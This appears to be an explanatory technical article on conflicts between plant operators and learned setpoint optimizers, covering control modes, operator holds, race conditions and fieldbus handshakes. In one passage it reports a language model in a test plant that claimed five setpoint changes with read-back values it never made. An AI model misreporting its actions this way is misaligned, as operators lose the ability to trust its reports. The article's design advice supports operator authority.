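# Setpoint contention between plant operators and learned optimizers

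## Setpoints, control modes and the software that writes them

A control loop is a group of devices in an industrial plant or large building that together keep one measured quantity at a target value, called the setpoint. Setpoint contention occurs when two parties give the same loop different setpoints and no effective rule determines which one holds. One party is usually an operator, the person in the control room or building who is responsible for running the equipment. In cases involving AI, the other is a learned optimizer, which is software trained on data that computes setpoints for many loops and writes them at fixed intervals, often every five minutes.

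### The loop and the layers above it

In a fired heater at an oil refinery, for example, gas burners heat crude oil as it flows through tubes inside a furnace, and the oil should leave at 350 °C. The US standards institute's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (NIST, 2023) divides a control loop into sensors, a controller and actuators. On the heater, the sensor is a thermocouple in the outlet pipe and the actuator is the valve on the fuel gas line. The controller is a small program that compares the measured temperature with the 350 °C setpoint and moves the valve.

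Most such programs use a formula called PID, for proportional, integral and derivative, which the *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) describes as dominant at this level:

$$u(t) = K_p\,e(t) + K_i \int_0^t e(\tau)\,d\tau + K_d\,\frac{de(t)}{dt}$$

Here $u$ is the valve position, $e$ is the setpoint minus the measurement, and the three $K$ values are constants that engineers tune for the particular heater. Suppose colder oil arrives and the outlet drops to 346 °C. The proportional term immediately opens the valve in proportion to the 4-degree error. The integral term adds up the error over time, so the valve keeps opening until the outlet is back at 350 °C, then stays at the wider opening that colder oil requires. The derivative term responds to how fast the error is changing, which helps limit overshoot. An operator who wants cooler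 oil types 345 into the setpoint field, and the loop adjusts the valve automatically.

In a process plant, these loops run inside a distributed control system (DCS), which also provides the operators' screens. In NIST's example of a DCS, a supervisory server sends setpoints to controllers around the plant and collects their readings. A building management system (BMS) does the same job for heating, cooling and ventilation in buildings. For example, a sensor reports the room temperature, and a controller signals a unit in the duct to let through more or less air.

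Each loop acts alone. The heater's temperature controller, for example, receives no data about the distillation column downstream, so operators or software must choose setpoints that make sense for the whole plant. Operators do much of this, but plants also had software for it well before machine learning. Model predictive control (MPC) calculates how a whole unit will respond to candidate moves and selects moves that respect the limits on equipment and product quality. Above MPC, real-time optimization calculates the most profitable targets. A learned optimizer works at this supervisory level. It may pass its values to an existing MPC or write them directly into the DCS, and in either case the layers below normally control the valves.

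The safety instrumented system in a refinery or chemical plant has sensors, logic and valves used only to bring the equipment to a safe state when a measurement crosses a preset threshold. On the heater it might cut off the fuel at 400 °C, regardless of what the operator, the loop or the optimizer has commanded. According to NIST, engineers traditionally kept this system physically separate from the control system, though some newer designs let the two exchange data. The safety system does very little about contention. If the operator wants 345 °C and the optimizer writes 356 °C, both values are far below the trip point, so the setpoint could flip between them for weeks without triggering the safety system.

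### What the operator can change in each mode

A loop's mode determines who supplies its setpoint and who supplies its valve position. Instrumentation Tools, a training site for instrument engineers, lists three modes for a loop that takes setpoints from a supervising computer: manual, automatic with a local setpoint, and automatic with a remote setpoint. In every mode, the operator uses a faceplate, a small on-screen window with the loop's setpoint, its output (the valve position, as a percentage) and buttons for changing mode. The details below come from the manual for ABB's 800xA, a widely sold DCS.

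In manual mode the operator sets the valve output directly, and the PID formula has no effect on it. The instrumentation text *practical pid controller features* gives maintenance as a typical reason for using this mode. If a technician disconnects the temperature transmitter while the loop is in automatic, the controller may react violently to the dead signal, so the operator first switches the loop to manual and adjusts the valve by hand, watching another thermometer if there is one. ManualsLib's *Single Loop Operation in Manual Mode* shows that the setpoint field on the ABB faceplate still accepts new values in manual mode. The process follows the manual output, however, so the number in that field can be unrelated to what the heater is doing.

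In automatic mode with a local setpoint, the operator enters the target and the controller moves the valve. ManualsLib's *Single Loop Operation in Automatic Mode*, from the same ABB manual, describes a setpoint that the operator can change and an output that is locked. A loop with no optimizer above it normally runs this way.

In automatic mode with a remote setpoint, the target comes from a source other than the operator. Instrumentation Tools gives the example of a furnace for heat-treating metal, where a computer sends the temperature controller a schedule, such as raising the temperature at a fixed rate and then holding it for a set time. The operator can see the incoming setpoint but cannot change it or the output. According to ManualsLib's *Section 8 Operation Examples*, the operator can press the Local button to regain control of the setpoint or the Manual button to take control of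 the valve.

Manufacturers use different terms for control modes, which matters when an engineer connects an optimizer to a system someone else configured. On the ABB system, a "remote" setpoint comes from another control block inside the DCS. A separate switch, Computer Mode, governs programs on an outside computer, according to ManualsLib's *Section 3 CCF Displays*. When the switch is set to Computer, the program can write the setpoint, the output and their modes, and the operator cannot. When it is set to Local, the operator can write them and the program cannot. The operator can always move the switch back to Local. Rockwell Automation's *Operating Modes* treats ownership and mode separately. A loop is under either program or operator control, and in automatic it uses the setpoint from whichever has control. Rockwell also has a hand mode, for when someone has taken over the valve from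 a switch in the plant, and an override mode, which typically sets the loop's output to a safe value.

### How often each party acts

A temperature loop like the heater's runs about once a second. NIST gives a range from milliseconds to minutes for loops in general. Supervisory software is much slower, and each level works on a longer horizon than the one below it, as IEEE's *Supervisory Control* describes. Sources differ on the timescale of real-time optimization, at the top of the hierarchy. Imubit's *What each plant automation layer does and where value leaks*, from a company that sells learned optimizers, gives hourly or less often, while *Machine Learning for Process Control of (Bio)Chemical Processes* (2023) gives hours or a few days. A learned optimizer with a five-minute cycle falls between the loop and these older programs. It writes 96 times in an eight-hour shift, and the heater's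 controller runs roughly 300 times between writes.

Operators do not change setpoints on a fixed cycle. They may leave one untouched for days and then change it three times in ten minutes because a pump is failing. They may also know things that no sensor measures, such as a maintenance job due to start in an hour.

The slow cycle suits some tasks much better than others. Rosenthal (2026), in *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark*, put a large language model above the control loops of a simulated distillation column. Every five minutes the model proposed two purity targets, and an unchanged MPC layer moved the actuators. When the column had to reach new targets away from its normal operating point, the strongest group of runs accumulated at most about 36 percent of the error of the MPC alone. When it had to hold steady against a feed disturbance, the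 combined system accumulated about ten times the error of the MPC alone. The study used one simulated column and mainly one language model, so the exact ratios may not carry over to other plants. The results do fit the usual design, in which fast layers handle disturbances and the slow layer picks targets.

### What makes an optimizer learned

An optimizer is learned when its model of the plant, or its rule for choosing setpoints, comes mostly from fitting data rather than from equations written by engineers. The boundary is a little blurry because conventional MPC also uses data. During commissioning, engineers nudge each input in turn, record the response, and fit a linear model to it. Imubit says it trains a nonlinear model on the plant historian, the database of past sensor readings and valve positions, and retrains it as equipment fouls and feedstock changes. Another approach is reinforcement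 learning, in which a program tries actions, in simulation or on real equipment, and adjusts its rule according to a numerical score. In all of these approaches, the optimizer's output depends on which inputs its builders included and what they scored. If the inputs include temperatures, flows and prices but nothing that marks an operator's intervention, the software does not take the intervention itself into account when it computes the next setpoint.

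Reinforcement learning can also tune the control loop below the setpoint. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026) distinguishes learned programs that tune the PID constants from those that act on setpoints and thermostats. A program that changes $K_p$ alters how quickly the heater reaches 350 °C but leaves that target unchanged, so setpoint contention arises with programs that write setpoints.

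Contention also requires the optimizer to write setpoints. Imubit recommends starting in advisory mode, where the software displays a recommended setpoint and the operator decides whether to enter it, so there is no contention. It can start when the plant moves to closed loop and the software writes the setpoints itself.

### Three forms of contention

The simplest form of contention is an overwritten setpoint. Suppose the optimizer has set the heater to 356 °C. The operator sees that one of the tubes looks too hot and types 345. Within five minutes the optimizer writes 356 again, and an operator who has moved on to another screen may not notice. On a system like ABB's, this can't happen if the engineers have used the mode switches as designed, because the operator has to switch the loop to Local before typing a value, and the computer can't change the setpoint in that mode. It can happen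 if the optimizer writes to the same field as the operator, or if some logic returns the loop to computer control without an alert.

Contention also occurs when a loop is in manual while the optimizer is still active. Suppose the operator is holding the fuel valve at 42 percent while a technician replaces the transmitter. The optimizer keeps writing temperatures to the loop, but they have no effect. If it does not read the loop's mode, it may raise the temperature it writes each cycle, or adjust other loops to compensate for the unresponsive heater. When the operator returns the loop to automatic, the result depends on how the engineers configured the setpoint to behave in manual.

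The remaining form is unsettled authority, where the plant has never decided whose value takes precedence. ABB's Computer Mode switch prevents the operator and the program from having write access at once, but it doesn't determine who may move the switch back to Computer, how long the operator's value should stand, or whether the next shift may undo it. Two engineers at the same plant could answer each of these questions differently in good faith.

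Checks on the optimizer's output do not necessarily stop it from reversing operators' decisions. Rosenthal also tested a gate that simulates each proposed target 30 minutes ahead and blocks any that would break one of nine constraints on product purity, liquid levels, physical feasibility and actuator range. None of the constraints concerns whether an operator has just chosen a different target (the simulation had no operators), so a safe target that reverses an operator's decision would pass.

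In *Engineering a Safer World*, the MIT safety engineer Nancy Leveson (2012) takes up a suggestion by Jacques Leplat, a French work psychologist, that accidents are most likely where two or more controllers, human or automated, act on the same process or on neighbouring ones. Leplat cited a study of the steel industry in which 67 percent of the technical incidents that damaged equipment occurred in areas of joint activity, although such areas were a small part of the total. The figure comes from one industry and concerns joint work in general, not software, so it is better evidence that shared control adds risk than of how much it adds.

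In Leveson's account, every controller acts on a model of the process. For a thermostat, the model may be just the current temperature, the setpoint and a few rules; for a person, it is a mental picture. With two controllers, each one's model also has to be right about the other. The operator at the heater believes that the loop is holding 345, while the optimizer's code treats the loop as available and responsive to its commands. Either assumption can be false without any component having failed. In *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026), Leveson argues that plant operators now mostly supervise automated controllers instead of running equipment directly, and that their mistakes often come from confusion about the current state of the system. She predicts that AI in process control will make this worse.

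Her clearest examples come from aviation. On the approach to Bangalore, the pilot of an Airbus A320 switched off his flight director, a cockpit guidance system, and assumed that the copilot would do the same. The copilot did not, so the aircraft entered a different automatic mode from the one recommended for an approach, which contributed to its crash short of the runway. In 2002 two aircraft were converging over southern Germany when the onboard collision-avoidance system and the ground controller issued conflicting instructions. One crew followed the system, the other followed the controller, and the aircraft collided. If both crews had followed the same source, the aircraft would have missed each other.

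## An operator changes a setpoint and the optimizer changes it back

The simplest form of contention is an overwritten setpoint. This example uses the refinery heater again, with invented numbers. Every five minutes, at 10:00, 10:05 and so on, the optimizer writes to the operator's setpoint field, replacing whatever number is there. All morning it calculates 350 °C. At 10:02 the operator notices a hot spot on one of the tubes and enters 342. After any setpoint change, the outlet temperature closes about 63 percent of the remaining gap to the setpoint every two minutes.

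| Time | Event | Setpoint (°C) | Outlet (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | Optimizer writes 350 | 350 | 350.0 |
| 10:02 | Operator enters 342 | 342 | 350.0 |
| 10:03 | | 342 | 346.9 |
| 10:04 | | 342 | 344.9 |
| 10:05 | Optimizer writes 350 | 350 | 343.8 |
| 10:06 | | 350 | 346.2 |
| 10:07 | Operator enters 342 again | 342 | 347.7 |
| 10:08 | | 342 | 345.5 |
| 10:09 | | 342 | 344.1 |
| 10:10 | Optimizer writes 350 | 350 | 343.3 |

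The first entry lasted three minutes before the optimizer changed it back. An operator who checked the screen at 10:04 would have seen 342 in the setpoint field and a falling temperature, as they would after a successful change. If nobody had looked again, the outlet would have been back at 349.7 °C by 10:11.

In the table the operator does look, and types 342 again at 10:07. Suppose this goes on, with the operator re-entering 342 two minutes after every overwrite. In each five-minute cycle the setpoint is 342 for three minutes and 350 for two, so the average is

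$$0.6 \times 342 + 0.4 \times 350 = 345.2\ \text{°C}$$

The operator never entered 345.2 and the optimizer never calculated it. In general, let $T$ be the length of the cycle and $d$ the operator's delay after each overwrite, with $d$ no longer than $T$. Then

$$\bar{s} = \left(1 - \frac{d}{T}\right) s_{\text{operator}} + \frac{d}{T}\, s_{\text{optimizer}}$$

The weights depend only on timing, not on the condition of the tube or the price of fuel. An operator who takes 30 seconds to react gets an average of 342.8 °C, and one who takes four minutes gets 348.4 °C. For an operator who comes back less than once a cycle, the weight on 342 is the share of time that it stays in the field. If the operator re-enters it every half hour, two minutes after a write, it stays there for three minutes in every thirty and the average is 349.2 °C.

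The average also doesn't show the effects on the equipment. Once the pattern settles, the outlet temperature swings between about 343.2 and 347.5 °C. The loop receives 24 setpoint changes an hour, and each one immediately moves the fuel valve in the opposite direction from the last. These movements wear the valve, and the temperature swings carry through to the distillation column downstream, so the plant might well do better with either setpoint held steady.

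Writing on every cycle is sound practice because messages get lost and a controller that restarts may come back with an old setpoint. A program that repeats its value every five minutes corrects these errors automatically, but it also overwrites the operator's entry. An optimizer that writes only when its calculated target changes delays the overwrite. The operator's 342 might then stand until 10:40, when the target moves from 350 to 351 and the setpoint jumps by nine degrees, long after the operator has stopped watching for it.

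### Absolute values and small steps

The optimizer in the example writes absolute values, sending its full target each time. Much published work on learned control does the same, including the supervisory programs that *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* reviews, which work within a comfort band. One of them sets a building's supply-water temperature, and the control loops in the rooms follow it.

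A controller described in *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (2026) has a coarser choice. It can turn each machine that supplies heat or cooling off, or run it at one of two predefined temperature setpoints. The restriction was meant to make real operation more stable, but it gives up some potential for optimization. It also means that if an operator chose a third setpoint, it would last only until the controller's next decision, unless something outside the learned program protected it. Operators have more reason to step in when they distrust how the equipment is being run, and the paper warns that even a well-performing program may run it in patterns far from the rules they know, which can reduce their acceptance of the program.

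Other optimizers move in steps. They read the current setpoint $s_k$, compare it with their target $s^*$, and move toward it by at most $\Delta$:

$$s_{k+1} = s_k + \max\left(-\Delta,\ \min\left(\Delta,\ s^* - s_k\right)\right)$$

Engineers limit how far the optimizer can move the setpoint in each cycle because a sudden eight-degree change can make the heater overshoot. With a limit of 1 °C per five-minute cycle, the optimizer raises the operator's setpoint from 342 °C to 343 at 10:05, 344 at 10:10, and 350 at 10:40. The number of cycles needed to undo a change is the size of the change divided by the step limit, rounded up, so undoing this one takes eight cycles, or 40 minutes. On a trend chart scaled from 300 to 400 °C, each step is one percent of the chart's height.

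The stepwise optimizer gives the operator more of the requested cooling. It leaves 164 degree-minutes (degrees below 350 multiplied by minutes), compared with 24 for the absolute optimizer, which allows eight degrees of cooling for three minutes. But nothing prompts the operator to check, because a drift of one degree every five minutes looks like ordinary plant behaviour, whereas a jump back to 350 at 10:05 might make someone ask what is going on. An operator who re-entered 342 once an hour would get an average of 347.3 °C, probably while believing that the heater was running close to 342.

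A small coding choice can make even this gradual return abrupt. If the program measures its step from the value it last wrote, which is still 350, it writes 350 again. This reverses the operator's eight-degree change in one move, but the program calculates the size of that move as zero.

### Comparing before writing

The usual defence uses the fact that the optimizer has a record of its own writes. In the example it works as follows:

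1. At 10:00 the program writes 350 and stores that number.
2. At 10:05, before writing anything, it reads the setpoint field and finds 342.
3. It compares the two numbers. They differ by eight degrees, so the code treats the 342 as someone else's entry.
4. It sets an operator hold on the loop. While the hold is on, 342 stays in force and the optimizer's writes to this loop stop.
5. It goes on optimizing the other loops, with this one fixed at 342 in its calculation, until somebody hands the loop back.

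If $w_{k-1}$ is the value last written and $r_k$ the value just read, the test in step 3 is

$$|r_k - w_{k-1}| > \delta$$

where $\delta$ is a tolerance, often called a deadband. The program needs one because numbers change a little in transit. If the calculation gives 349.87 and the DCS keeps one decimal place, the program reads back 349.9. A test for exact equality would then find a "human" entry on nearly every cycle, and the optimizer would lock itself out of its own loops. Rounding to one decimal place shifts a number by at most 0.05, so the tolerance has to exceed that. It also has to be smaller than any change that an operator might make on purpose. With a tolerance of 0.5 °C, an operator who trims the heater from 350 to 349.6 triggers no hold and loses the change at the next write.

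Some optimizers have another deadband, which skips a write if the new target is close to the value already in the field. This avoids unnecessary valve movement. Without a hold, a program that skips differences below 1 °C leaves the operator's 349.6 in place indefinitely but overwrites the 342, which presumably mattered much more, after three minutes.

Even with a well-chosen tolerance, the comparison can give the wrong answer. If the DCS caps the setpoint at 348, the optimizer writes 350, reads back 348 and sets a hold that no operator requested, so the program should also read the DCS limits. The comparison can also miss a hold that the operator does want. Suppose the setpoint is 350 and the operator retypes 350 to keep it there because a technician is about to start work. The values match, so the program sets no hold, and the optimizer can move the setpoint to 354 at the next cycle. The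 operator therefore also needs a button that sets the hold directly.

A real system at the Korea Institute of Energy Research has a similar defence. Joo and Kim (2026), in *Narrow and Deep*, connected language models to a working test plant that supplies very dry air to a chamber. The models can change setpoints only through a single write path of fixed code. For each command, the code checks whether the setpoint is on the list allowed for the run, whether the value is in range, and whether a person has written to the plant recently. It then limits the step size, the change per hour, the total change and the time between changes. After these steps, it writes the value, reads it back and records the command.

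In 14 live runs, this layer refused 25 of the 61 commands the models sent. Fifteen named a setpoint that the run did not allow, nine exceeded the limit on total change, and one exceeded the limit on step size. No person wrote to the plant during any run, so the check for human writes never had to block anything. The experiment is good evidence that a layer of this kind can restrain a model that tries to change the wrong setpoint, but it doesn't show how well the layer protects an operator.

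The runs also give a reason not to rely on the model for the comparison. In one run, the model issued no commands for three hours and ten minutes, but its responses reported five setpoint changes, four of them with read-back values. Twice it read the setpoint, found it unchanged, and attributed the difference to the plant. If the comparison had used the model's responses as the record of past writes, it would have found a mismatch and put a hold on the loop, although no operator had changed the setpoint. The stored value in step 1 therefore has to come from a log of writes that the control system accepted.

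Language models in general seem to have trouble attributing a change to the right party, judging by another of Joo and Kim's tests. The test replayed a real incident in which a series of setpoint changes had come from outside the models' own server. The average score across four models was between 40 and 55 percent of the available points, depending on how the models received the notes on the incident. Scores varied between batches of trials, so these averages are rough.

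### What the hold covers and how it ends

A hold on one loop can fail to achieve what the operator wanted. Suppose oil enters the heater at 250 °C and the operator lowers the outlet from 350 to 342 to cool a hot tube. This cuts the heat that the burners must supply by about 8 percent. The optimizer leaves the held setpoint alone but raises the feed rate by 9 percent to recover lost profit. The burners return to about their old output, and the tube is as hot as before. The check in the Korean plant is broader because it detects whether a person has written to the plant at all. That catches the workaround, but in a refinery with hundreds of loops and several operators, someone has nearly always written something recently, so the optimizer would hardly ever run. A workable compromise is for engineers to list in advance which loops belong together, so that a hold on the heater's outlet temperature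 also stops the optimizer from raising its feed.

Holds also differ in how they end. A check for "recent" writes is in effect a hold with a timer. With a 30-minute window, the optimizer leaves the 342 alone until 10:32 and replaces it at 10:35. That suits a brief disturbance but not a damaged tube. A hold without a timer stays until someone releases it, and operators forget to, which is a familiar problem in building operation. The choice depends on whether it is worse for a hold on that loop to end too early or last too long, so a single default for the whole plant is probably a poor idea.

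However it ends, the program should start from the 342 in the field and move in steps. The optimizer's target may have moved to 352 in the meantime, and writing that at once would raise the heater's setpoint ten degrees just as the operator releases it. Here the slow approach does no harm, because the operator has just agreed to the change and can watch it happen.

### The race between check and write

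The comparison can miss an entry the operator makes while the optimizer is calculating. The optimizer reads the field at 10:05:00, finds the 350 it last wrote, and starts calculating. The operator enters 342 at 10:05:12. The calculation finishes at 10:05:20, and the optimizer overwrites the 342 with 350. At 10:10 it reads 350, which matches its last write, so it sets no hold. The operator's entry was in force for eight seconds, and the optimizer has no record of it.

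If operators make entries at random moments in the cycle, the chance of losing one this way is the length of the gap divided by the length of the cycle. With a 20-second gap in a five-minute cycle, the chance is 1 in 15, so a plant where operators make ten entries a day on optimized loops would lose one every day and a half on average. Reading the field again immediately before writing might shorten the gap to half a second, which would reduce the chance to 1 in 600 and the losses to one every two months. The chance never reaches zero, because the check and the write are separate network messages and the operator can always act between them.

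Reading the value back after each write is a common fix for rounding errors, but it creates another way to miss an operator's change. If the operator types 342 between the optimizer's write and its read-back, the program stores 342 as its own value. At 10:10 it finds no difference and writes 350.

Because of these gaps, the hold has to be in the DCS, with the optimizer's comparison as a backup. The optimizer and the operator write to separate fields, and the controller uses the operator's number when the hold flag is on and the optimizer's when it is off. When the operator types 342, the controller stores the number and turns on the flag in a single operation. The loop then ends up at 342 whichever entry arrives first. If the optimizer's 350 arrives before the operator's entry, the loop switches to 342 when the flag turns on. If the 350 arrives after, it goes into the optimizer's field and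 doesn't affect the valve.

Putting the flag in the controller also protects against optimizer software failures. A program that crashes and restarts may have lost the value it last wrote, leaving it nothing to compare the current setpoint with. An engineer may start a second copy by mistake, or an update may drop the check. The flag blocks the writes in all these cases, provided it survives a controller restart. Adding the flag takes engineering work on every loop the optimizer writes to, although many systems already have control modes that act as a form of write permission, such as ABB's switch between Local and Computer.

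Imubit tells customers that its optimizer maintains "operator override capabilities". The operator at 10:02 had that capability in the literal sense, since the field accepted the 342. A buyer would want to know whether an override survives the optimizer's next write, and which system stores the flag that protects it.

### What the operator's screen has to show

An ordinary faceplate has one setpoint field, and the number in it looks the same whoever wrote it. With a hold in place, the heater's faceplate at 10:06 would need to look something like this:

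| Item | Display at 10:06 |
|---|---|
| Setpoint in force | 342.0 °C, from operator |
| Optimizer's target | 350.0 °C, blocked |
| Hold | On since 10:02, hot tube, with operator's name |
| End of hold | On release, no timer |
| Controls | Hold, Hand back |

The operator can see from the setpoint's source whether the entry worked. The optimizer's target shows where the setpoint will go when the hold is released, and if the target moves further from the held value over the shift, the operator may have reason to ask whether the hold still makes sense. The note on the hold is mainly for the next shift, who would otherwise find a heater eight degrees below its usual temperature with no explanation. If the optimizer moves the setpoint in steps, the trend chart should also mark whether the operator or the optimizer wrote each value, because otherwise a slow drift back to 350 is easy to mistake for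 a change in the process.

The display should announce a new hold only once. An alarm for every blocked write would sound 12 times an hour on each held loop, and operators would soon learn to silence it. Control Global's *Best practices for override control* recommends that the process graphic indicate an active override. The trade magazine's article covers an automatic arrangement in which a temperature controller takes over a valve from a flow controller when the process gets too hot. The recommendation also applies to holds, since in both cases the loop is following a command that someone looking at the screen would not expect.

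Plants can also look for overwriting in their records. *When Operators Become the Controller*, from Control Station, which sells loop-monitoring software, proposes counting each loop's mode switches, setpoint changes in automatic, and manual output changes as an early sign of poor automation. According to the same paper, many plants examine operators' actions only after an incident. The operator who re-enters 342 every five minutes would stand out, with 12 interventions an hour. The count works badly for a stepwise optimizer, though, because an operator who doesn't notice the drift doesn't intervene. A better search would look for operator entries that the optimizer reversed within the next hour, whether or not the operator tried again.

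### MCAS on the Boeing 737 MAX

The best-documented case of an automatic function repeating a command that people had just countered comes from aviation, not from a plant or a learned optimizer. The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), conventional flight software on the Boeing 737 MAX, pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, when a sensor indicated that the aircraft was flying at too steep an angle to the air. According to the US aviation regulator's review, FAA (2020), a pilot who trimmed the nose back up reset MCAS on releasing the trim switch, and if the sensor reading was still falsely high, a new nose-down command followed five seconds later. Each command moved the stabilizer a fixed amount from its current position, so the commands added up unless the pilots cancelled each one in full. Boeing had discussed repeated activation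 during development and judged it no worse than a single one, assuming pilots would cancel each command. On Lion Air flight 610, which crashed off Jakarta in October 2018 and killed all 189 people on board, one sensor read about 21 degrees higher than the other. In the last six and a half minutes the flight recorder logged 26 nose-down commands, and the pilots trimmed up after all but the last. Quartz's *Lion Air’s deadly flight was a 13-minute struggle between man and machine* cites a count of 26 such exchanges by Peter Lemme, a former Boeing engineer, which fits the recorder's log if he included an activation about two minutes after takeoff. The captain cancelled most of the movement each time, then handed control to the first officer, who made shorter corrections, and the trim setting fell from 5.4 units to 0.3 in under a minute. After a second crash, of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302,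 killed 157 people in March 2019, regulators grounded the fleet and Boeing rewrote the software. MCAS now acts only once each time the angle becomes too steep, and using the trim switch no longer resets it. It does not act when the two sensors differ by more than 5.5 degrees, and it stops moving the stabilizer while the pilots can still control the aircraft's pitch with the control column alone.

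## A loop switched to manual beneath an active optimizer

If the optimizer keeps overwriting an operator's setpoint changes, the operator can switch the loop to manual, as operators also do for maintenance. The optimizer's writes then stop affecting the heater, but they can still cause problems when the loop returns to automatic.

Suppose a technician spends two hours replacing the heater's temperature transmitter. At 10:00 the operator switches the loop to manual, leaves the fuel valve at 42 percent, and watches the outlet on another thermometer, which stays close to 350 °C. The controller keeps the last usable measurement when the signal fails, so the optimizer reads 350.0 °C on every cycle. The optimizer has calculated a target of 352 °C and raises the setpoint by 1 °C whenever the reading is below target. Because the reading never changes, it raises the setpoint 24 times, to 374 °C by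 noon.

The technician connects the new transmitter, which reads 350, and the operator switches the loop to automatic. The error is now 24 degrees. If the controller's gain is 2 percent of valve travel per degree, the proportional term alone comes to

$$K_p\,e = 2 \times (374 - 350) = 48\ \text{percent}$$

The valve goes from 42 to 90 percent in one move, and the heater starts firing towards a temperature 22 degrees above the optimizer's target.

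### Bumpless transfer and setpoint tracking

The usual protection against the jump is bumpless transfer, in which the controller starts the PID formula from the valve's present position. It does this by choosing the initial value of the integral term so that the whole formula gives 42 percent at the moment of the switch. Endress+Hauser's *ControlCare Application Designer* (2010), a manual for software that configures plant controllers, lists four starting rules for one of its PID programs. On the heater, with 20 percent as an example of a fixed bias, they would give these results:

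| Starting rule | First valve position |
|---|---|
| Last manual position (the default) | 42% |
| Last manual position plus proportional term | 90% |
| Fixed bias | 20% |
| Fixed bias plus proportional term | 68% |

The 48-point jump therefore occurs only on a controller that adds the proportional term at the start. The default avoids the jump but leaves the setpoint at 374. With an integral time of four minutes, the integral term opens the valve by about 12 points in the first minute, and the heater approaches the same temperature more slowly. An operator who watched the valve only at the moment of the switch would see nothing wrong.

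The size of a jump can also be hard to predict from the gain. In *PID giving smaller "kick" than expected*, a post on a forum for users of Emerson's control systems, an engineer describes switching a loop with a gain of 2 to a remote setpoint 10 units away. The engineer expected the output to jump by 20, but it jumped by about 8. This is one person's report, but it is a good reason to test the switch on each type of controller before an optimizer goes live.

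Setpoint tracking removes the error itself, because the controller keeps copying the measured temperature into the setpoint field while the loop is in manual. If the optimizer writes 351, the controller replaces it with 350 moments later, so the 24 steps never add up. At noon the setpoint and the measurement are both 350, and the loop returns to automatic with no error to correct.

Tracking discards the loop's previous setpoint. If the outlet drifts to 338 in manual, the loop will hold 338 when it returns to automatic, and the operator has to remember to raise the setpoint back to 350. Engineers therefore decide for each loop whether to enable tracking. It suits a heater, where a sudden change of firing is the main danger, better than a tank whose level should always return to the same value.

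### Modes and write permission

Tracking protects the heater from the optimizer's old writes, but the optimizer has no indication that the loop is in manual. Foundation Fieldbus, a standard for digital networks in process plants, provides that indication. Sensors, valves and controllers from different makers exchange values over the network, and each runs small programs called function blocks. One block might read a temperature, another run the PID formula, and another position the valve.

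A PID block has eight modes, four of which matter most here:

| Mode | Source of the setpoint | Source of the valve position |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Operator | Operator |
| Automatic | Operator | PID formula |
| Cascade | Another function block | PID formula |
| Remote cascade | Program on an outside computer | PID formula |

A learned optimizer would normally use remote cascade mode, writing its setpoint to a field reserved for outside computers and separate from the operator's. According to Rosemount's *Foundation Fieldbus Blocks* (2000), the manual for the company's fieldbus devices, the PID block takes its setpoint from that field only in remote cascade. If the operator switches to automatic and enters a setpoint of 342, the optimizer's value therefore does not affect the valve.

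Each block stores a target mode, which someone has requested, and an actual mode, in which it is running. The block determines its actual mode by checking conditions in order of priority. From highest to lowest priority, the modes are manual, automatic, cascade, and remote cascade, so any condition that requires manual keeps the block out of the modes below it.

The difference matters if the technician unplugs the transmitter without telling the operator. The signal's status becomes bad and the block drops to manual by itself, but its target mode is still remote cascade. When the new transmitter sends a good signal, the block can go back to remote cascade without anyone touching it, perhaps while the technician is still calibrating. Both manuals describe an option that also changes the target to manual, so that the loop waits for an operator. In both, the option for setpoint tracking in manual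 depends on the target mode, so it does not cover a block that dropped to manual because a sensor failed.

An optimizer needs both the actual mode, which shows whether its writes will have any effect, and the target mode, which helps to show whether a person or a fault took the loop out of the optimizer's control.

The protection depends on the optimizer writing only to its own field. A program with wider network access could write to the operator's setpoint field or change the target mode. Fieldbus blocks have a permissions parameter, in which the operator grants a higher-level device the right to change the target mode, the setpoint and the output. But the block does not enforce these permissions because, as Endress+Hauser explains, it "has no way to know what is writing to it". Other devices have to respect the setting, and Rosemount notes that its own devices do not use it. On Rockwell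 Automation's controllers, by contrast, a program can select cascade, automatic or manual only while the loop is under program control. On a fieldbus system, the engineers have to restrict the optimizer's network account so that it can write only to the remote setpoint field.

The permission parameter still has one useful feature, a "denied" flag that turns on when the operator withdraws permission and that the operator cannot clear. The optimizer's program clears the flag before it starts work and checks it afterwards. If the operator withdraws permission at 10:02 and grants it again at 10:04, an optimizer that checks at 10:00 and 10:05 finds permission granted both times, but it can tell from the flag that somebody took control in between.

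Setpoint limits need similar care. An engineer might enter 340 and 355 as the lowest and highest setpoints for the heater, expecting them to restrain the optimizer. In Endress+Hauser's blocks, these limits apply in automatic mode, where the operator enters the setpoint. They apply in cascade and remote cascade only if the engineer also selects an option to enforce them there. The limit on how fast a PID block's setpoint may change does not apply in those two modes, so the optimizer's own software has to limit its steps.

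### Status signals and the handshake

Fieldbus blocks send a status with every value they exchange. In remote cascade the PID block returns its working setpoint to the outside computer, and the status attached to it shows whether the block can accept a remote value. Handing a loop back then takes four steps:

1. While the loop is in manual, the block returns its setpoint with the status "Not Invited". The optimizer stops planning moves for this loop and copies the returned setpoint as its own starting value.
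2. The operator changes the target mode to remote cascade, and the status becomes "Initialization Request". In the meantime the loop usually runs in automatic.
3. The optimizer writes the same setpoint back with the status "Initialization Acknowledge".
4. The block switches to remote cascade and uses the optimizer's values from then on.

With this exchange and setpoint tracking, the heater goes back to the optimizer at 350, and the optimizer's first write is 351. If the optimizer communicates only once per cycle, up to five minutes can pass between the operator's request and the reply. An operator who sees no response may press the button again or assume the handback failed, so it makes sense for a small, faster program to handle the handshake.

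A fieldbus block's status can also mark its returned value "High Limited", which lets the program tell a cap from a person's entry and avoid a false hold.

The signals become more important when loops are stacked. Suppose the heater's temperature loop sends its output to a fuel-flow loop, which moves the valve. An operator who is worried about the valve puts the fuel-flow loop in manual but leaves the temperature loop alone, with its target mode still set to remote cascade. An optimizer that checked only that target mode would keep writing. According to *FF AO in Out of Service and PID in IMAN*, a forum thread that quotes Emerson's help pages, the upper block goes into "initialization manual", a mode in which its output follows the value the lower block sends back, and stays there until the lower block is back in cascade. While it is in that mode, the upper block can send "Not Invited" to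 the optimizer.

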